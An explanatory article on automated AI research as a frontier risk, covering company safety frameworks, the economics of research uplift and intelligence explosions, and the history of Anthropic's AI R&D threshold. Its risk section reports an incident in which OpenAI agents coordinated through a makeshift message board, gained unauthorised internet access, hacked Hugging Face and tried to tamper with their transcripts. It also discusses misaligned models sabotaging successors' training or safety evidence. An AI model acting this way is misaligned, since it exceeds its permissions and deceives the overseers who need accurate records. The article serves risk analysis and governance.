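# Automated AI research and self-improvement as a frontier AI risk category

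## What is automated AI research, and why is it called a risk?

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the research and engineering that produces better AI. Three of the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, watch for it in their safety policies alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. The US standards agency NIST leaves it out of its risk profile for generative AI, and the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models mentions AI that creates or improves other AI only as one possible source of "loss of control".

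Automated AI research is considered a risk because of the worry that AI progress could become too fast for developers, governments and everyone else to respond. Senior figures from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other laboratories share this worry. In a joint statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, they wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it.

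### How people build a frontier model, and how much of the work AI can do

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, divides the work of building one into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. A typical improvement starts as an idea, such as a change to the training data or the algorithm. Someone codes it and tries it on a small model, because full-size trials are expensive. If the gain looks likely to hold at larger scale, the change goes into the main training run, which can take three months or more. Further training then turns the raw model into a usable assistant, and evaluators test what it can do and how safely it behaves.

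*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why AI may automate AI research before most other work: nearly all of the research happens on computers, and much of it has clear measures of success. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

AI's role in AI research has grown in steps. In Anthropic's early days, staff wrote the code themselves. From 2023 they asked chatbots for short snippets and pasted the output into text editors. From 2025 they used coding agents, models that act through software tools, to write and edit whole files. Current agents also run code and pass hours of work to other agents. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave the company's model, Claude,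 little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this work would normally have taken two to three days.

Full automation is the far end of the scale, where the system also decides what is worth working on. Anthropic thinks AI still falls furthest short in choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends. When its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, they designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. According to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision by August 2026.

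### Help, replacement and recursion

When an AI system helps researchers, people stay in charge of each piece of work. They get more done, but the pace of research still depends on how fast they can read, decide and check. At Anthropic, for example, human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

Replacement takes people out of some research tasks or, at the extreme, all of them. A company's research is then limited by how many copies of a model its computers can run, which could far exceed the number of researchers it could hire. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could produce some 20 million researcher-days of work every day. They divide the roughly 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that OpenAI can generate daily by the roughly 5 × 10⁵ tokens that AI agents have used on research tasks of up to eight hours. They allow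 for a tenfold error in either direction, and the estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same with little human input. Replacing researchers does not guarantee this loop, because a company could automate every experiment while people still set the direction. Anthropic treats that as a separate future from one in which AI systems design their own successors. In June 2026 it wrote of the full loop, "We are not there yet", and it considers the human-directed version the more likely path at present.

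News coverage often blurs the difference between AI that helps with AI research and AI that does it alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". It also reported Clark's forecast of a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Evidence that AI speeds up research does not establish this far stronger claim.

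An "intelligence explosion" is one possible result of the loop. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The loop could run without causing one, because extra research labour might not speed up progress that much. Good ideas might become harder to find, experiments might need more computing power than the company has, some tasks might be hard to automate, and long training runs might limit how quickly new generations of models can follow one another.

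### Four routes from faster research to harm

A model that helps someone make a biological weapon contributes directly to injury, whereas one that excels at AI research creates risk indirectly, by changing how soon other capabilities arrive and who has them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore describes such skill as a "cross-cutting risk factor" that could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, shows that Meta goes further and treats automated AI research only as an enabling capability to account for when testing for other dangers, not as a threat.

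Because the harm is indirect, each route to it needs several things to go wrong, and the case for each is still mostly argument.

Automated AI research could bring other dangerous capabilities before the safeguards against them are ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that it could, on its own, make all the other threats the policy covers "develop very quickly". For harm to follow, automation must first greatly speed up AI progress. The gains must then extend to a dangerous field, which might not happen in biology, where progress may depend on slow and costly laboratory feedback. Defences must also lag, and someone must obtain the capability and use it. Chan and colleagues use the example of a pandemic to explain why defences might lag. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines,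 ship them and give them to patients one at a time. In cybersecurity, the gap may stay small because attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of software. AI systems could also help defences by doing safety research. The argument is strongest where protection depends on factories, clinics or legislatures.

Human oversight could fall behind the pace of the work. This becomes dangerous if AI systems produce more code and analysis than people can check, the company continues anyway, and the unchecked part contains a serious fault. Companies can use AI to check AI, and Anthropic already runs an automated reviewer on proposed changes to its code. When the company applied the tool to past work, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chat service. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so the tool is useful, but it would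 have missed most of them too. People who stop doing the research may also gradually lose the expertise they need to judge it, as Chan and colleagues point out.

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could influence how its successors are trained. It would need access to the next model's training data, code or safety tests, and enough skill to alter them unnoticed. The alteration would also have to survive the rest of training. Anthropic adds that such a model might tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe. In its essay, Anthropic also raises the possibility that, without any deliberate sabotage, the occasional misbehaviour of present models could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

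Some elements of this risk have appeared in practice. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident is evidence that agents can get around their restrictions and interfere with records, but not that they have corrupted a successor, which would require sustained influence over training.

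One company or state could gain a sudden lead, or a thief could steal the model. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no party can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. A government might turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might strike or threaten first. For this kind of harm to occur, research would have to speed up so much that imitators couldn't keep up, and whoever held the lead would have to be willing to exploit it. Imitators have kept close so far. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed ones. A four-month lead means little at the current pace, but it would matter much more if a company could make years of progress in that time.

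Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model without paying for the research. The thief would still need a great deal of computing power to run it as a workforce of researchers, so a well-equipped state is a more serious concern than a criminal gang. Company insiders would not face that obstacle, and Anthropic recommends controls that would bind even the chief executive.

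### Risk before release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models within the company, including models it has not released. It matters little for most misuse risks, because a terrorist cannot use a model that only the developer can access. It matters a great deal for automated AI research, because the developer is the main user and puts its newest systems to work on research before releasing them to the public.

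*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains why this problem is distinctive. Internal models are more capable than public ones and face little outside scrutiny, and a model that automates research needs extensive access to the company's code, training infrastructure and computing power. A misaligned model would need the same access to affect its successor. Pistillo, in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), reports a related concern that AI systems designing their own successors could prevent humans from understanding and auditing the process. Delaying a launch until safety tests are finished would block most outside misuse, but the company could already have exposed itself to sabotage, theft or a loss of oversight.

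Some company rules reflect the difference. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards for misuse only before external release, but for AI research skill it also requires them before "high-risk internal deployment". OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that its model Astra had to undergo before wider use inside the company.

### From Good's argument to company frameworks

The idea dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough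 to explain how to control it. The argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast the argument as a question about how fast intelligence grows when it is reinvested in improving itself, and called that an open problem. The modern concern assumes less than Good did, since a system need only excel at AI research to start this cycle of improvement. Companies began addressing the subject in their policies in 2023, when METR introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed on 18 December with its own framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) summarises.

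A frontier safety framework is a company's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do if they appear. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, and six of them named automated AI research as a threat. The frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability or observed effect that call for stronger safeguards. The company tests its models for signs that they are approaching a threshold. If a model reaches one, the company must tighten security around the model's weights, restrict what the model can do for users, or both. Many frameworks also commit the company to halt deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready.

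OpenAI uses "tracked category" for a risk area with set thresholds, and the term also fits equivalent areas in other companies' frameworks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the criteria in OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework: a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. AI self-improvement met these criteria, so OpenAI tracks it alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity, even though its harm would come through other capabilities. OpenAI placed autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, in a separate group of "Research Categories," which either need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously or pose no direct risk themselves.

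## How does faster research work turn into faster AI progress?

A labour uplift of 2x, meaning that a company's researchers do twice the work they would do without AI, speeds up progress in its models by much less than 2x. Part of that progress comes from training each generation of models with more computing power, rather than from research. Research also depends on more than researchers' work, because they have to test most ideas in experiments that need computing power of their own.

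### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute (T) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). A new method that lets a developer reach the same level of ability with a third of the compute has the same effect as tripling the compute used with the old method.

Effective compute is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their yearly growth factors multiply. If each grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 9x a year. These rates are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where 9x a year is twice as fast as 3x a year, because something that grows 3x a year takes two years to grow 9x.

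The 3x figure is a round number based on uneven evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5x a year for small-scale pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) to 10x a year for the whole process. It also says the stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3x a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, although that money pays for more than training.

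### From 9x a year to 81x

Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of progress. At baseline, effective compute grows 9x a year, with 3x from training compute and 3x from algorithms. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 81x (9 × 9). If training compute still grows only 3x, algorithms must supply the remaining 27x. Algorithmic progress would then have to be three times as fast, because 27x is three years of it at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3).

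The next step is to ask how much extra labour would triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function for output that needs more than one input. Here it makes the pace of algorithmic progress proportional to

Lᵃ × E¹⁻ᵃ

where L is research labour, E is the compute available for experiments, and the exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts. A 1% increase in labour raises the pace by a%. If a is one half, the pace depends on √L × √E. With experiment compute on its usual path, √L has to triple, so L has to rise 9x. The comparison is with the labour the company would have had at that moment without AI.

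Under the same formula, doubling labour multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by √2, or about 1.4, so algorithms improve 4.7x a year instead of 3x. Effective compute then grows about 14x a year, far short of 81x. Measured in logarithms, overall progress is about 20% faster.

These answers depend heavily on the exponent, which nobody has measured well. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes 0.55 as a best guess and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Greenblatt also attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms, whereas the example above attributes half. With the larger share, algorithmic progress needs to speed up by only 2.5x to double the overall pace. The table applies the formula to both cases.

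| Exponent on labour | Uplift needed to double progress, if algorithms supply half of it | Uplift needed, if algorithms supply two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39x | 21x |
| 0.5 | 9x | 6.3x |
| 0.55 | 7.4x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 4.8x | 3.7x |

Much of the public disagreement about uplift figures arises because people have different cells of this table in mind. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that staff felt about 4x more productive with its model Claude Mythos Preview, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about 40x. Redwood Research objected that a true 40x speed-up of everyone at the company would do far more than double progress. The formula gives a figure near 40x only with an exponent of about 0.3. In the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubling progress takes around 8x.

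"Uplift" also has more than one meaning. A 4x serial uplift is as useful as having every employee think, type and hold meetings four times faster. A 4x parallel uplift is as useful as having four times as many employees, which helps less because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponents above apply to serial uplift. Greenblatt's estimate for April 2026 was about 1.55x, well below what staff reported. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd started from a similar figure of 1.6x and concluded that overall progress was only about 1.2x faster.

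### Why the uplift has to keep rising

The example so far describes the speed-up at a single moment. Over time, returns diminish because researchers find the easiest improvements first, and each later one takes more work. Before AI contributed much, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips every year, which kept progress roughly steady. If progress speeds up, researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. If the uplift jumped to 9x and stayed there, progress would speed up sharply, then slow back towards its old rate.

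Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that research effort must grow 3x a year to keep algorithms improving 3x a year. On that assumption, sustaining the faster pace of 27x would require effort to grow 27x a year. Experiment compute that grows 3x a year contributes √3 of this, or about 1.7x. Labour must contribute the remaining factor of 15.6, and because only its square root counts, it has to grow 243x a year. Hiring might supply 3x. AI would have to supply the other 81x, so the uplift would have to triple every three months just to keep progress from slowing.

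*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning to estimate the uplift at Anthropic. It starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment. Cotra reasons that such a doubling would require algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster, and widens the range to 2–3x because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain. Assuming labour and experiment compute are equally important, the labour uplift is the square of that, or 4–9x. Several months of faster progress have since made ideas harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate for today to about 10x, but says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

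The exponent is the weakest part of this derivation. The range of 4–9x becomes roughly 3–5x with an exponent of 0.7, and 10–39x with an exponent of 0.3. Cotra's allowance for diminishing returns is also small if the acceleration was at the upper end. On the 3x figures, an uplift that started at 4x would need to reach 10x after about five months, while one that started at 9x would need to reach 27x after three. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, which fits the estimate, but such reports deserve little weight by themselves. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

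### Is work other than coding a strict bottleneck?

In a Cobb-Douglas model, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. The opposing view is that some part of research sets a hard limit on overall progress. If AI writes code in seconds but people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results, faster coding might soon stop helping.

Thomas Kwa (2026) tested this idea against a figure from Anthropic, in a note that METR published although some of his colleagues disagree with it. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, then even instantaneous coding would only free enough time for researchers to double that other work. The amount of code they could use would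 also only double, so an eightfold rise would be impossible.

Milder bottlenecks are compatible with the figure, but only if researchers now spend unusually little of their time coding. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and is 0 for a strict bottleneck and 1 for a Cobb-Douglas production function. At 0.3, AI would have to make each hour of coding about 114 times as productive, and Anthropic's researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. At 0.5, each hour would be 23 times as productive and coding would take up 17% of their time, which Kwa treats as the edge of the plausible range.

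Kwa's estimate of the overall uplift changes little with this elasticity, from 2.75x at an elasticity of 0.5 to 2.83x (the square root of 8) at 1 and 3.07x at 3. If code is a poor substitute for other work, only an enormous gain in coding speed could explain the eightfold output, and that gain would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers must have moved nearly all their time into coding, so the gain per hour was smaller. When Kwa also assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

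The argument depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write longer code for the same function. If it writes 1.83 times as much, a rough figure from METR's 2025 trial, the uplift drops to around 2x. People also use AI to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and they may spend more time coding because it has become more fun. For the strict bottleneck to hold, though, about three-quarters of the new code would have to be worthless. Kwa thinks longer code explains only part of the rise, because output per person went from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level in a single quarter when AI already wrote most of the code.

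Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. With Greenblatt's weights, that would make overall progress about 1.4x faster. Kwa's estimate is much lower than Cotra's 10x, partly because Kwa counts only the help that AI gives with coding and wrote four months earlier, before several model releases.

### Is experiment compute a strict bottleneck?

Kwa's analysis doesn't address a second possible limit, the compute available for experiments. Researchers who write eight times as much code still can't run eight times as many large experiments on the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware. Experiments already use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research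 and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) replaces the Cobb-Douglas function with a more general one in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute can take any value. If the two inputs have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the pace of algorithmic progress. Doubling overall progress in the worked example required that pace to triple, so under these assumptions no amount of AI labour could achieve it while compute stayed on its old path.

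Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how companies' inputs changed as relative prices changed, but Cunningham and colleagues judge the results inconclusive. The answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report that, if they must, the limited data suggest software progress could not sustain an explosion by itself. But they add that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research could improve those extrapolations.

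*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a little evidence against a hard limit close to today's pace. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

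### Does the loop compound or fade?

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. It will compound if better AI adds research labour faster than further improvements become harder to find.

Researchers summarise the balance in a number called r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the workforce, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, each round of improvement adds less labour than the next round requires, and progress slows.

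Most early estimates of r were above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 paper for Forethought that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, cite later central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Davidson and Tom Houlden, both at Forethought, also expect software progress to jump at the moment of full automation, to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8.

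These estimates assume that AI has already taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop sustains itself at the present level of automation. They multiply three quantities: how strongly algorithms respond to research effort (which they put at about 1), how strongly research effort responds to more capable models, and how strongly capability responds to better algorithms (about 6.5). The loop accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, so the second quantity must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. That means a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, would have to make research about 15% more productive. Using the gains that engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been roughly 9% since coding agents appeared. On those numbers the loop still fades, although the 9% has been rising.

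This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The value of 1 for the first quantity is based on algorithms and research effort both growing 3x a year. If algorithms instead improve 10x a year, the highest estimate the paper cites, that quantity rises to about 2.1 and the requirement falls to about 7%, which the estimated 9% exceeds.

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, adds a second condition in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Earlier models implied that enough copies of a weak researcher could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips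 over more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, though the efficiency figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out limits on experiment and training compute, so it cannot settle the dispute over compute bottlenecks.

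Another objection is that the historical data behind all these numbers come from a period when researchers had ever more compute. Some algorithms pay off only in very large training runs, and an AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips would lack the growing compute that helped past researchers find and use them. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson give the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of such an algorithm. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson accepts that this effect weakens the case for an explosion. He thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and their compute grows little between measurements. This is a guess about company practice, and Davidson asks companies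 to publish the data that would test it.

Each round of a self-improvement loop takes time, even if the gains compound. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capabilities can approach infinity at a finite date, as they do in some economic models, only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. Long training runs make that hard, though companies can also improve an existing model with further training. The result still allows for faster-than-exponential growth, which could be fast enough to overwhelm safeguards.

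An acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model-building, especially those where a computer can check the result, than with others. If a piece of code already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and progress then depends on the parts where AI helps less. The gains may also be narrow. Models could become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at work that depends on scarce data from the outside world.

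## What does Anthropic's threshold say?

Anthropic would consider automated AI research to have reached a dangerous level if either its models could replace its entire research staff or AI progress doubled for reasons plausibly tied to automation. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets out both tests. That version was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

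The threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. But for now Anthropic looks only at AI research, because AI systems are probably strongest there and their effect is easier to assess.

### Replacing the research staff

To meet the replacement test, Anthropic's models must be able to do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", which the company defines as within a factor of five. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for up to $5 billion a year would be within the limit.

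The threshold depends on what the models could do, so they could meet it even if Anthropic replaced no one. It is demanding because it covers the whole research staff, including the people who choose which problems to work on, which Anthropic still finds AI weak at. Models that could fill 90% of the research jobs would not meet it, however much they sped up the company's work.

### Doubling the pace of progress

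The acceleration test can detect that kind of partial automation. Anthropic would meet it if AI capabilities as a whole improved as much in one year as they previously did in two. In the company's example, effective compute would grow 81x in a year instead of 9x.

To meet the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

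A made-up company shows why both matter. Suppose its best sustained pace before AI began to help was 9x a year, but good ideas have since become scarce, so it would now manage only 4x without AI. If AI raises that to 16x (4 × 4), it has doubled the pace, but the company doesn't meet the test because doubling its old record would take 81x (9 × 9). Now suppose instead that the company could have reached 16x a year without AI by buying a huge number of chips. Reaching 81x would still double its old record, but it would need 256x (16 × 16) to double the pace it could have reached without AI.

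Anthropic can take the historical baseline from its records, but it has to estimate what its researchers would achieve today without AI. Even the historical baseline involves judgement, because the company must decide when AI's contribution became significant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI. If so, the faster pace of 2025 could count towards the baseline and make the threshold harder to reach.

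A pace counts as sustained if it lasted at least three model generations, so a single unusually large jump can't set the baseline. This makes the threshold easier to reach, because counting such a jump would raise the baseline. The three-generation rule applies only to the baseline, and Anthropic doesn't specify how long the new, doubled pace must last.

Anthropic can also meet the test with a forecast, because the policy covers a doubling that the company would "observe or expect". Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is over, so a company that waited for them could, as Zinner points out, make its safety decisions too late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic relied on expectations about future models when it declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026, but it had stopped METR from publishing forecasts of how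 those models would score.

Under the last condition, it must be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, rather than from hiring more people, buying more chips or becoming more productive in general. Anthropic doesn't have to prove this. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues, so a one-off gain that left progress faster but steady wouldn't qualify.

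### How the wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication but none for AI research. In October 2024 the company downgraded the replication threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, because it had decided that replication abilities at the level it first considered didn't require stronger safeguards. In the same revision it added a threshold for systems that could significantly advance AI development. It feared that rapid, unpredictable advances could outpace its ability to assess new risks, and it thought that skill at AI research might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

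In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold in two to clarify which abilities would require safeguards beyond those it already planned. As quoted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, a model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and AI R&D-5 if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling roughly means the growth of effective compute.

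Anthropic promised that if a model reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, it would write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them. In a May 2025 revision, the company explained that the danger at this level generally came from AI systems sabotaging its work from within, and didn't depend on anyone stealing the model weights.

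By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but said such assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 had a single threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". This had been the working definition of AI R&D-5, so the lower threshold disappeared just as models were getting close to it. Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite was that it no longer wanted to promise costly safeguards that its rivals might not adopt. It also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed, since doing so could force it to pause, and that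 fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

A new risk category, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, took over part of the lower threshold's purpose. It covers systems with enough access and skill to sabotage the training of their successors. Anthropic promises to describe these systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in its Risk Reports. It also concedes in version 3.4 that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder safeguards.

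Readers noticed that the phrase about compressing two years of progress could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would have set a much lower threshold. Anthropic ruled out this reading in version 3.1, released in April 2026. The company described the edit on its website as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition in the policy's changelog.

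The July 2026 revision covers a case in which AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stays flat or even slows because of something else, such as a shortage of good ideas. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". It reasons that if such obstacles keep offsetting AI's help, progress may well continue without speeding up. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

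This exclusion makes sense if the main danger is that new capabilities will arrive too quickly. It makes less sense for the danger of sabotage, which depends on how much of the research AI does. A company could hand most of its research to AI without speeding up overall progress. In that case, Anthropic would have to rely on the separate category for misaligned systems.

### What crossing the threshold triggers

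Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop training or deployment. Anthropic has plans of its own that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. It also makes more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Danger | Anthropic's own plans | Anthropic's recommendations for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
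| Theft of a model | Run unconventional research projects aimed at security that could withstand the best-resourced attackers | Make a strong argument that theft won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if the thief is a leading state |
| Insiders | Keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems | Make a strong argument that even people with full access couldn't get significant help in causing a catastrophe |
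| Misaligned models | Test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining its internal workings | Make a strong argument that models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |
| Misuse by customers | Get better at finding ways around the company's safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them | Make a strong argument that the product won't significantly help even state-backed users cause a catastrophe |

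Anthropic mostly promises to carry out security projects, while it recommends a level of protection for the industry to reach. It could complete every project it plans and still be unable to keep a determined state out. The recommended level is roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe Level 4 as enough to prevent state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Before the rewrite, Anthropic presented this level as its own commitment.

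The company's plans are not firm promises either. They come partly from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and says are "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had launched the security projects. On 6 October it completed its goal for in-house safeguard testing, nearly three months ahead of schedule, according to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had built an automated system to look for ways around its safeguards and compared the system's findings with those of outsiders in its reward programmes for biological weapons safeguards.

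Anthropic also recommends a higher standard of evidence for the industry. Because a misaligned model could tamper with safety evidence, developers should consider that much of it may be suspect. The company thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

The most concrete consequence of crossing the threshold is external review. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must obtain an external review of a report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a governance body separate from the board) can each decide that a report meets these conditions.

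Reviewers receive a version with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the reasoning, the level of risk and whether the redactions are justified. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal ties to anyone there. They can't disclose trade secrets or other confidential information, but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company.

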